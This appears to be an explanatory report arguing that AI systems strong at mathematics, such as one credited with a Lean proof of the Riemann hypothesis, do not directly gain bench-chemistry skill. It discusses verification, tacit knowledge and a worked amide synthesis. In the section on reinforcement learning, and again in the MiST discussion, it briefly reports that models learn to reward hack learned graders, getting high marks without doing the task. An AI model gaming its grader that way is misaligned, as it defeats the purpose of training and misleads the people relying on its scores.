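# Why skill at mathematics does not carry over directly to experimental chemistry

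## What mathematics, prediction and bench chemistry each demand

Experimental chemists make substances and measure them. Much of their work is synthesis, which means building a molecule from simpler ones that a laboratory can buy. A synthesis ends with a powder or liquid in a vial, plus measurements good enough to convince other chemists of what the vial contains. Mathematical work ends with a proof, which is complete once someone has written it down correctly. During 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, and some people expect the same systems to soon make molecules just as well. Judging that expectation requires some knowledge of how a chemist gets from an idea to a finished product.

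### From idea to product

An amide forms when a carboxylic acid and an amine join and give off a molecule of water. *(3,4,5-Trifluorophenyl)boronic Acid-Catalyzed Amide Formation from Carboxylic Acids and Amines* (Ishihara, Ohara and Yamamoto, 2002) describes how to make an unremarkable one, N-benzyl-4-phenylbutyramide. It is a good example because it appeared in *Organic Syntheses*, a journal whose editors repeat every procedure in their own laboratories before printing it, so the results of two separate groups are on record. The journal's editor in chief, Danheiser (2025), writes in *Instructions for Authors* that all organic chemists have known the frustration of trying to repeat a reaction from an ordinary journal article. He and David Amos checked the amide procedure.

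The chemist first chooses a route, usually by retrosynthesis, which means working backwards from the target to materials on sale. Here one step back is enough, because splitting the target at its amide bond gives 4-phenylbutyric acid and benzylamine, both catalogue items. These two react sluggishly on their own, so chemists often turn the acid into something more reactive first, such as an acid chloride. Ishihara and colleagues instead used a boron catalyst, one molecule for every hundred of amine, which repeatedly activates acid molecules inside the flask. This method requires an extra synthesis to make the catalyst. A route that is sound in general can also be wrong for the substrate, the starting material on which the chemist runs the reaction. For this reason, *Hints for success in the lab*, a guide from a research group at Oregon State University, advises comparing several published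 procedures and trying a reaction on a tenth or less of the available material.

The submitting group used benzylamine as supplied, at 99% purity, while Amos and Danheiser distilled theirs. Benzylamine absorbs carbon dioxide from the air, so the contents of an old bottle may not match the label. *How to be a Successful Organic Chemist*, a teaching manual from Portland State University, lists cruder mistakes that beginners make, such as picking up acetic acid when they need acetic anhydride, or misplacing a decimal point and weighing out 0.01 g instead of 0.1 g.

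Setting up this reaction mostly means keeping water out, which is hard because the reaction produces it. When Ishihara and colleagues mixed the activated acid with benzylamine at room temperature, amide began to form, but the reaction stopped short of halfway because water had broken down the activated acid. The chemist therefore dries the flask with a flame, fills it with argon and fits above it a glass extractor holding calcium hydride, a solid that removes water by reacting with it. The toluene solvent boils, condenses, trickles through the solid and drips back dry. A damp flask or a leaky joint can ruin the reaction without any sign at the time.

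The mixture boils for sixteen hours. During a run like this, chemists take tiny samples and spot them on a silica-coated plate, where a rising solvent carries different compounds to different heights (thin-layer chromatography, or TLC). According to Oregon State University's guide, they do this within minutes of starting, after one hour, after five hours, and just before stopping. The guide also says that the printed reaction time is meaningless. Stopping too early leaves some starting material unreacted, and heating for too long may turn the product into something else.

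Cooling and diluting is enough to stop the amide reaction. Other reactions need a chemical to destroy whatever is still reactive, and some of these chemicals leave metal residues that take a long time to remove by stirring. Next the chemist shakes the mixture with dilute hydrochloric acid, which converts leftover benzylamine into a salt that dissolves in the water layer, and then separates the two layers. This is the work-up, and it can go wrong in ways that no reaction scheme shows. The product may dissolve in the water layer. The University of Rochester's *Workup Troubleshooting* includes two more problems among its "nightmares": the two liquids may form an emulsion that does not separate, or a gooey solid may float between the layers and hide the boundary. Even in this procedure the two groups had different results. The submitters saw two layers form at a point where the printed procedure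 has one, and needed an extra extraction and a wash with base.

The chemist next purifies the yellow residue by dissolving it in warm solvent and letting it crystallise, which leaves most impurities in the liquid. Running that liquid down a column of silica recovers more product, but some compounds decompose on the silica. The Portland manual also warns that a careless student can easily keep the waste instead of the product.

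Characterisation means measuring a substance to establish what it is and how pure it is. The white crystals melted between 79 and 80°C, a narrow range that suggests a pure compound. Their nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum, which reveals the surroundings of each hydrogen atom, had signals for nineteen hydrogens, as the formula requires. An elemental analysis found 80.34% carbon, compared with a calculated 80.60%. None of these measurements is enough alone. Elemental analysis, for example, cannot distinguish a compound from its isomers, which have the same atoms joined differently. Samples also pick up solvent, or plastic from a squeeze bottle, which can add misleading peaks to the NMR spectrum.

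The last number is the yield, the amount of product as a percentage of the most the starting materials could give. The benzylamine in the flask could give about 7.60 g of amide, and the chemists got between 7.11 and 7.18 g, or 94–95%. For the catalyst, the submitters had obtained 89%, but Amos and Danheiser obtained 51%, even after recrystallising the leftover liquid three or four more times. The published notes contain no explanation. Part of the gap may arise because the product is a mixture of the boronic acid and its anhydride in varying proportions, and because every recrystallisation leaves some material behind. Still, Amos and Danheiser were experts following other experts' unusually detailed instructions. Organic Syntheses now tells its authors that a spread of more than 10% between runs may point to unidentified variables.

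Nobody seems to have properly measured how often experiments fail outright. Oregon State's guide says 90% of new experiments fail, but this is a rule of thumb meant to console students. The Portland manual estimates that in a class of twenty, between one and five students have an experiment fail in a given week, even though at least three people have piloted each procedure. An article on the teaching website Master Organic Chemistry argues that organic chemistry is fairly predictable if the temperature, the atmosphere and the purity of reagents and solvent are controlled, whereas experiments in biomedicine are far more sensitive. These accounts can both be true, because a well-tested procedure in clean glassware mostly works, but research consists largely of procedures that nobody has tested yet.

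### Four stages, and the place of prediction

The Portland manual points out that if the theory or the instructions for a student experiment were wrong, the whole class would fail. When only some students get product, the cause must lie in what each of them did. Understanding a reaction and planning it well are therefore separate from making it happen, so it helps to divide experimental chemistry into four stages. *Explaining* means giving a correct account of why something happens, such as why water stalls the amide reaction. *Planning* means choosing the route, the quantities, the conditions and the checks. *Executing* means carrying out the plan with real material. *Confirming* means using measurements to establish what was made.

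Skill at one stage of the work does not guarantee skill at the next. A student who can recite the mechanism perfectly may still discard the product by mistake. Machines can be similarly uneven. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that act on real specimens, describes two opposite cases. A liquid-handling robot running a script works on physical samples, while a person decides which experiments to do. A Bayesian optimiser, a program that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment, may leave every physical operation to a person.

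Xu and colleagues also distinguish between the conditions someone sets, the conditions that occur and the conditions an instrument records. In the amide synthesis, the oil bath is at 120°C, but the liquid in the flask gets no hotter than boiling toluene, about 111°C, and a badly placed thermometer might show a third temperature. A poor result could come from a bad choice of experiment or from a good choice badly carried out, and a single overall score does not show which. It therefore matters which of the four stages a study of AI in chemistry measured.

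Prediction belongs mainly to planning. A chemist or a program predicts *in silico* (by computation, without physical experiment) that certain starting materials will give a certain product, perhaps with a figure for the yield. Ishihara and colleagues' trials show some of the detail a good prediction has to get right. Their catalyst worked on many acids and amines, but one bulky acid needed a hotter solvent. Several acids that exist in left- and right-handed forms lost less than 2% of their handedness, but mandelic acid lost a little more. A trained chemist could probably explain each of these results afterward. Predicting such results for a substrate nobody has tried is harder, and only a measurement can settle whether the prediction was right, which is the main difference from mathematics.

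### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis places all the function's non-trivial zeros on a single line in the complex plane, which gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. The hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude.

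He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. The result is a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four separate grounds for certifying it.

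One thing people must check is that the formal statement means what they think it means, since a computer can confirm only that a proof proves the statement as coded. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, includes a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as valid code, though it would reject any supposed proof of it. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already included a formal statement, reported in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) and vetted by experts, so Claude did not write its own.

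The remaining grounds for accepting the proof are mechanical. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, some written by outside programmers in other languages, accepted every step. In a separate check, Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the 175,187 files. He later ran similar checks on a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

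The checkers establish that the theorem follows from the axioms, about as firmly as anyone has established anything, but they do not provide an understanding of why it does. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein's own guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still left thirteen steps without an outright proof in classical terms.

A verifier is a procedure that decides whether an answer is right, and Lean is an extremely good one for mathematical proofs. It requires only the files and a big enough computer, and it gives the same result anywhere. Verifying the amide requires a balance, a melting-point apparatus and a spectrometer, which are of no use until someone has made the compound. A system therefore also needs more time and materials to learn from its mistakes in chemistry.

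### Three claims that people run together

Alpöge closed his announcement by calling what he had seen "one dawn across science of something far greater" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). He did not mention chemistry, but when people apply a remark like that to chemistry, they tend to argue over three different claims as if they were one.

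Mathematical skill is useful in chemistry. Chemists use mathematics to calculate quantities and reaction rates and to interpret spectra, and a Bayesian optimiser is a mathematical method for choosing experiments.

A more careful claim is that mathematical skill helps with explaining and planning but is not enough by itself to carry out an experiment or confirm its result. This claim would be doubtful if a system trained only on text and proofs could write instructions that let novices reliably make a pure product, and could then show that the product was pure.

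The third claim is a forecast that such skill will soon be enough, once laboratories connect the models to robots. Its proponents can accept that a model cannot do physical work, because they expect engineers to solve that problem soon. The forecast fails if robots carry out the plans and the products still come out wrong, or if nobody can identify the products with certainty.

The careful claim and the forecast could both be true, since robots might supply what the mathematics leaves out. The rest of this report tests both against evidence from laboratories, because proofs can't settle either one.

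## The theoretical argument: feedback, hidden variables and small energy errors

The theoretical argument that mathematical skill is not enough at the bench rests on four premises. Reactions give slow and noisy feedback, while a proof checker gives exact feedback with very little time or effort. A flask contains things that nobody has listed. A small error in a predicted energy becomes a large error in the result. Nearly every step of a synthesis loses material. Each could be true without the others, and some are considerably stronger than others.

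### Learning from a million graded answers

AI companies teach models mathematics and programming partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program grades them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. This works best when the grading is automatic and exact. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had its model put the final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so a simple rule could check it. DeepSeek chose not to grade with a second neural network because, in large training runs, models learn to get high marks from such a network without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking.

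Even a modest academic project needs a lot of grading. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained mid-sized models on mathematics for 200 steps. At every step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, which comes to about 1.6 million graded answers. If each answer were instead a run of the sixteen-hour amide synthesis, a single flask would be busy for about 3,000 years and would use roughly five tonnes of benzylamine. Robots that run hundreds of tiny reactions in parallel would greatly shorten the time, but someone would still have to buy the chemicals and measure the products.

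The AI researcher Jason Wei generalizes this in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His rule is that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results contain little noise, and the score can rank solutions. Wei thinks progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there.

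Chemistry does better on this list than one might expect, because chemists mostly agree on what a good result is and yields are numbers. A yield can show that one poor attempt was better than another, whereas Lean only accepts or rejects a proof. Chemistry does badly on speed and noise. A training program that received only the lower of the two yields for the boron catalyst, 51%, couldn't distinguish a bad procedure from a problem that day. Repeating the reaction helps, but random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many. Repetition doesn't reduce an error that affects every run in the same way, such as one caused by a contaminated bottle.

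The premise is true, but it applies to only one way of learning. Human chemists become competent after far fewer than 1.6 million reactions, so learning chemistry does not always require that much feedback. A model can also learn from published reactions, and a computer can grade its answers in a fraction of a second by comparing them with the published results.

### What a model must know first

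Bran, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *MiST*, tried this kind of training and found that it fails completely if the model doesn't know enough chemistry to begin with. They used two small Qwen language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tasks included predicting a reaction's product and naming the reaction type. The models had to read and write molecules in SMILES, a notation that represents a structure as a line of text. Benzylamine, for example, is NCc1ccccc1, where the two 1s mark the atoms that join to close the ring.

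When Bran and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter model, it predicted 0% of products correctly. Reinforcement learning makes some of a model's answers more common at the expense of others, so if every answer is wrong, there is nothing to reward. They concluded that before reinforcement learning, a model must be able to handle the notation and must already produce the right answer at least occasionally.

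To supply both, they first trained the model on about 2.9 billion tokens (fragments of words) of chemistry papers, chemistry-related web pages and descriptions of compounds, and then on about a billion tokens of questions and worked examples. It then predicted 25.2% of products correctly when it reasoned before answering. Reinforcement learning raised that only to 29.8%, so most of the improvement came from studying chemistry. Reinforcement learning contributed more than the chemistry training to naming reactions, where accuracy rose from 12.1% to 30.1% with the chemistry training and then to 63.9% with reinforcement learning.

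Bran and colleagues also devised a test to predict which models would benefit from reinforcement learning. They damaged SMILES strings by randomly deleting some of their structural characters, and measured how strongly a model preferred the intact versions. The score is the gap between the two groups, in standard deviations, and they put the threshold for success at about 1.5. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.97, and the chemistry training raised this to 1.74. Size alone evidently didn't produce this skill, since a model from the same family with ten times as many parameters scored only 1.09, while a 24-billion-parameter model from another company, Mistral, scored 2.32.

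This is good evidence that reasoning ability can't substitute for chemical knowledge. But people have written down the kind of knowledge these small models lacked, and today's leading models have probably been trained on far more chemistry, so they may well meet both conditions already. The study also covered only explaining and planning. The grading rewarded agreement with a recorded structure, which doesn't discourage implausible or dangerous suggestions, and Bran and colleagues did not test reaction rates or spectroscopy. One could try to grade new reactions with a program trained to estimate their yields, but DeepSeek avoided trained graders of this sort because a model can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

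### Things in the flask that nobody listed

A theorem comes with all its premises. A computer can list every axiom behind a Lean proof, but no chemist can run a comparable check on a flask. One way to write the problem is

y = f(x, u)

where y is the yield, x is everything the procedure specifies, such as quantities, temperature and time, and u is everything else that affects the result. In the amide synthesis, u includes any damp in the glassware and the age of the benzylamine. A model that learns from written procedures sees x and y but never u.

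In the catalyst example, two groups used the same written procedure, but one got 51% and the other 89%. A program given that procedure has to return one number. Guessing 70% keeps the larger of the two errors as small as possible, but it is still 19 percentage points off for each group. Reasoning harder about the procedure can't remove that error, because the procedure doesn't include the cause of the difference.

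Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, makes a similar point about biology in *Machines of Loving Grace*, even though he is very optimistic about AI. He writes that biologists have plenty of data but always lack clear data that separates the effect they care about from "the other 10,000 confounding things that are going on". Most chemical reactions are far simpler than a living cell, so the problem should usually be smaller in chemistry.

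Often u hardly matters. The two groups whose catalyst yields differed so much got almost identical yields of the amide. Reasoning can also help to find a hidden variable. Anyone who knows why the amide reaction needs dry conditions will suspect a damp flask first, and can propose drying it more thoroughly and repeating the reaction. A trace of metal that nobody knowingly added is much harder to guess. In either case someone has to test the guess by experiment, so the premise is a stronger argument about executing and confirming experiments than about planning them.

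### How 1.36 kcal/mol becomes a factor of ten

For a reaction to happen, the molecules have to pass through a high-energy arrangement called the transition state. The free energy needed to reach it is the barrier, ΔG‡, and the rate constant k, which sets how fast the reaction goes, depends on it exponentially:

k ∝ exp(−ΔG‡/RT)

Here R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. If a chemist predicts the barrier and the true value is higher by an amount δ, the true rate is the predicted rate multiplied by exp(−δ/RT). The rate is therefore wrong by a factor of ten when

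δ = RT ln 10

At room temperature (298 K), RT is 0.592 kcal/mol and ln 10 is 2.303, so δ is 1.36 kcal/mol. This is small by chemical standards, since breaking an ordinary carbon-carbon bond takes more than 80 kcal/mol.

An error of this size can make the difference between a usable reaction and an unusable one. In a simple reaction where one molecule rearranges, with a barrier of 22 kcal/mol, half of the material reacts in about 25 minutes at room temperature. That time becomes about four hours if the barrier is 1.36 kcal/mol higher, and two and a half minutes if it is 1.36 kcal/mol lower.

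The same arithmetic applies when a reaction can give two products. As long as neither product turns back or changes into the other, their ratio depends on the difference between the two barriers, ΔΔG‡:

ratio = exp(ΔΔG‡/RT)

Suppose a program predicts 19 parts of the wanted product to 1 part of the unwanted one. That ratio corresponds to an energy difference of 0.592 × ln 19, or 1.74 kcal/mol. The table shows the actual outcome if that energy difference is wrong by various amounts.

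| True difference minus predicted (kcal/mol) | True difference (kcal/mol) | Ratio of products | Share of wanted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.36 | 3.11 | 190:1 | 99.5% |
| 0 | 1.74 | 19:1 | 95% |
| −1.36 | 0.38 | 1.9:1 | 66% |
| −2.00 | −0.26 | 1:1.5 | 39% |

At 190:1 the chemist may not need to separate the products. At 1.9:1 a third of the product is the wrong compound, and separating the two may be difficult. An error of 2 kcal/mol in the unfavorable direction makes the unwanted compound the main product.

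This premise is sound physics, but how much it matters in practice varies. Two similar transition states tend to share the same calculation errors, which cancel when one barrier is subtracted from the other. A strong predicted preference also survives moderate errors, since a ratio of 1,000:1 that is wrong by a factor of ten is still at least 100:1. An error of one or two kcal/mol matters most when the predicted preference is modest. Separately, the calculation may describe the wrong mechanism, as chemists have sometimes computed a plausible route that the molecules did not take.

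Working chemists rarely calculate barriers. They reason from similar reactions, and a language model can do the same. But even without a calculation, anyone who confidently predicts 95% of one product is in effect claiming to know the energy difference to within a fraction of a kcal/mol. Human chemists deal with this by running the reaction and adjusting the conditions. Sensitivity to small energy errors therefore explains why everybody needs experiments, but it is no reason to think that an AI system will predict worse than a person.

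### Losing material along the way

The overall yield of a synthesis is the product of the yields of its steps, so it can be low even when each step has a respectable yield. Ten steps at 90% give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Twenty steps at 80% give 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so the chemist has to start with about 87 molecules for every molecule of final product.

The loss also makes later mistakes harder to recover from. After fifteen steps at 80% yield, only 3.5% of the original amount is left. If step sixteen destroys it, the chemist may have to go back to step one and spend weeks making more. In a proof, a failed attempt at the sixteenth lemma (an intermediate result on the way to the theorem) uses up computing time, but the first fifteen lemmas remain true, and a model can reuse them while it tries a thousand versions of the sixteenth. Repeated failure is therefore workable in mathematics, while a chemist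 near the end of a long synthesis may have enough material for only one or two attempts.

Good planning reduces the damage. Suppose a chemist rearranges the same twenty steps to make one half of the molecule in ten steps and the other in nine, then joins the halves in the last step. The longest path is now eleven steps, with a yield of 0.8¹¹, or 8.6%. The chemist can also rehearse a risky step on a cheap molecule with a similar structure. A strong reasoner should be good at finding such plans, but each plan still depends on predictions that may be wrong. The premise also matters little for short syntheses, such as the one-step amide.

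### The evidence that reasoning carries over

The best counterargument is that general reasoning already works well beyond mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and physicists in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run its own code, got 49 right at an average cost of under three dollars. In several cases the researchers first marked Astra wrong and then found that the error was in the human solution. Astra also solved all four problems from electronic structure theory, the branch of physics that chemists use to calculate energies like those in the table above.

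Other physics tests support the same conclusion, though less uniformly. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, and the strongest models got more than 95% right. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed the assumptions behind published results and asked five models to work out the consequences without outside help. Scores ranged from 18.6% to 74.4%. The tests used different models and marking schemes, so the lower scores don't contradict the higher ones, but they do suggest that success depends on how the problem is set.

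All of these are calculations with a definite answer. Chandra and colleagues call theirs "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. They point out that a physicist does such a calculation only late in a project, after choosing a theory and a question worth asking. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard, though they acknowledge that they have not measured this. Physicists draw this distinction even within theoretical physics, which needs no materials, so it should apply at least as much to laboratory chemistry.

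It is also unclear how much of the success in physics came from mathematics. Companies train their leading models on nearly everything, and Astra still solved 46 problems without the web, which suggests to Chandra and colleagues that such models have memorised much of the physics literature. Experiments on smaller models isolate the effect of mathematics better. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to a 14-billion-parameter model using only mathematics problems. Its score on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions that includes chemistry, rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. Training on mathematics can therefore improve answers about science, but most of the more than 20 existing mathematically strong models they tested had failed to carry their gains over to other subjects.

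Later experiments were mixed as well. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), models trained on mathematics improved on unfamiliar mathematics tests, but their gains did not readily extend to code, science or logic, and the largest models got worse at a logic puzzle. Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same mathematics problems and found that the models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. Mathematical training would then help in another subject if the same strategies work there, and could do harm if it crowds out the strategies needed there. All of this evidence comes from text and code, so it supports transfer to explaining and perhaps to planning.

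### Whether intelligence or experiment is the bottleneck

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. One of their reasons, restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, gives the example of self-driving cars, which took so long partly because developers needed road trials of one version to gather the data for training the next.

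In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated whether AI could avoid this kind of delay. Cotra suggested that a model might learn mostly from games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, and then apply what it had learned to messier tasks. Narayanan agreed that substantial transfer or convincing simulations would count against his view. He added that the harm done by errors matters as well as the difficulty of collecting data. This applies to chemistry, where a wrong prediction on paper does little harm but a wrong reaction can use up the last of an intermediate.

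A chemistry simulation accurate enough to rely on is a serious possibility. Physicists worked out the equations that govern electrons about a century ago, and the main obstacle since then has been the computing needed to solve them accurately for many atoms. Finding better ways to solve them is a mathematical problem, and AI systems are now very good at mathematics. To predict rates within a factor of two at room temperature, a simulation would need energy barriers accurate to RT ln 2, or about 0.4 kcal/mol. If it were also fast, it could evaluate millions of proposed reactions, which would greatly weaken the premises about both feedback and energy errors. The problem of hidden variables would remain, because a simulation includes only the substances someone has put into it.

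Amodei accepts many of the same limits as Narayanan but expects intelligence to overcome more of them. He uses the economists' idea of marginal returns to ask how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. The limiting factors he lists include data, the speed of the outside world and the predictability of complex systems. He names waiting for chemical reactions as a delay with "no obvious way to speed it up". But he expects intelligent systems to eventually find ways around most limits other than the laws of physics, for instance by inventing better methods of measurement.

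He also rejects the idea that AI will only analyse data that other people collect. He imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them, either by controlling laboratory robots or by instructing people, as a professor instructs graduate students. Programming skill matters because software controls many laboratory instruments, and a model that writes good code can operate them. But that skill would not make the reaction in the flask run faster, or reveal an impurity that no instrument was set up to detect.

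Amodei's main evidence comes from the history of biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that the same few people often make these discoveries. His best example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists now use to edit genes. Biologists had known of it since the 1980s but took about 25 more years to realize they could repurpose it. This suggests to him that the field lacked insight. A lack of insight is probably part of the explanation, but some of those years went into experiments that established how the bacterial system works, and a cleverer biologist would have needed those results too. Amodei also estimates that more talent could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold, but this is a judgement from experience, and he offers it for biology, not chemistry.

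Suppose a chemistry project takes twenty rounds of experiments, one after another, each with two days of thinking and two days of laboratory work, for a total of eighty days. A system that thinks instantly would still need forty days for the laboratory work. If it also chose its experiments so well that it needed only five rounds, the project would take ten days. Amodei's optimism is therefore reasonable where a few well-chosen experiments can replace many worse ones, as they might in the search for the best solvent and temperature for a well-understood reaction. The saving is likely to be smaller when the result depends on an unrecorded variable, because even an excellent reasoner may need many rounds to identify it.

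## Studies of laboratory practice: skill that written procedures leave out

A written procedure can leave out impurities that nobody knew were there and skills that the people who have them cannot describe. Both omissions matter for language models, which learn most of their chemistry from text. Sociologists have studied these skills since the 1970s, often by interviewing and watching physicists, and chemists have collected many cases of unrecorded impurities.

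### Polanyi on knowing and telling

Tacit knowledge is know-how that practitioners use but have not written down, or cannot. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, who was a professor of physical chemistry at Manchester in the 1930s and later turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, uses cycling as an example. People who ride well may not know how they keep their balance, or may be completely wrong about it. He argues that they attend to the ride as a whole and only rely on the small movements that make it up. If they attend to the movements instead, they ride worse.

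Polanyi counted recognition as the same kind of skill. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease, but they learn to diagnose it only by practising on patients. A chemist who can tell from the look of a cloudy solution that crystals are about to form probably has a similar skill.

Motion studies can identify the movements in a skill, but Polanyi argued that people who learn these movements separately must still discover the knack of putting them together. He also argued that when teachers pass on a skill, their instructions always leave a gap, which pupils close by their own intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher could not tell them. This seems right, but it doesn't show that only a human pupil can close the gap.

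Polanyi had already applied similar ideas to chemistry in *The Value of the Inexact* (1936), a letter to a philosophy journal. He argued that chemists depend on vague notions such as "relative stability" and "tendency", and that every rule in chemistry has important exceptions. If chemists had restricted themselves to exact laws, he thought, their subject would have stopped developing. The letter is a good argument against expecting chemistry to behave like mathematics, but a weaker one against language models, which can learn vague tendencies from thousands of examples without any exact law.

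### Seven laboratories and a laser

The best-known evidence about tacit knowledge comes from physics. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. It was cheap, and anyone who had already built a simple version could build another in a few days. To learn how the skill spread, the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, Collins 1974).

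Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Twice, people tried to learn from a go-between who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

Part of the reason was that the successful builders did not know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. Yet a third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the misunderstanding wasted perhaps six months and £2,000. Builders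 could also overlook something important. Only an experienced visitor noticed that one laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people had thought insignificant.

Secrecy was also part of the reason. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and a member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that the information in a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also acknowledged that he had chosen an unusually suitable case, a new device that nobody had learned to build during their training. The study therefore shows that the articles of the time were inadequate, not that no text could ever be adequate. A later article included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American group that decided to work from it still began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances.

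Secrecy explains less of a second case, also from physics. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, follows a Glasgow group trying to repeat a Russian measurement of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates after being set ringing. For about twenty years, a team in Moscow had reported much longer times than anyone in the West could obtain. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread, and friction between the two shortens the vibration. The Russians had published that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, but they could not put into words how much to use.

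A member of the Moscow team came to Glasgow and demonstrated his methods. For one of them, he greased a fine silk thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists copied him and found that only some people had the right kind of skin, so they began to distinguish "Fred-grease" from "George-grease" in their notebooks. They also learned patience from their visitor, who would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed a value. They had been inclined to accept one after a morning of similar readings. In June 1999, on his second summer visit, they finally obtained a result comparable to the Russian ones.

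### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps people from writing it down. Henry's *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* explains them with examples from medicine, but chemical ones are easy to find.

*Relational* knowledge could easily be written down, but it stays unwritten because of how people deal with one another or what they pay attention to. For example, a chemist may always rinse a flask with the reaction solvent before using it, but leave this out of the procedure because it seems too obvious to mention.

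*Somatic* knowledge stays unwritten because of the limits of human bodies and brains. Chemists learn by feel how hard to swirl a separating funnel so that the two liquids mix without forming an emulsion. They can't state the force they use, although an instrument could measure it.

*Collective* knowledge depends on social judgements that vary with context. "Dry" toluene for one reaction may be too wet for another, and a product pure enough to use in the next step may be far too impure to test as a drug. Chemists learn what "dry" and "pure" mean in each case by working among other chemists. Any procedure can specify a number instead, but someone has to judge which number is appropriate.

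Collins argues that people could in principle make all relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but could never make collective knowledge fully explicit, even with enormous computers. It therefore matters which kind of knowledge laboratory craft is. Taber (2013), reviewing the book for a journal of chemistry education, classes as collective the craft that passes between laboratories only when people move. The details of the laser and sapphire cases mostly suggest otherwise. Someone could measure and write down the inductance of a transformer or the thickness of a film of grease. The patience that the Glasgow group learned is harder to classify, because it involves judging when a result is good enough to believe. Collins acknowledges that the boundaries between the kinds are not always clear.

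### The experimenter's regress

Tacit knowledge makes failed replications hard to interpret. If a chemist repeats a published reaction and it fails, the original claim may be false, or the chemist may have done the experiment badly. Normally, getting the right result shows that the experimenter was competent, but scientists can't use this test when they disagree about what the right result is. They need competent experiments to find the right result, but can't tell which experiments were competent until they know it. Collins called this circular problem the experimenter's regress.

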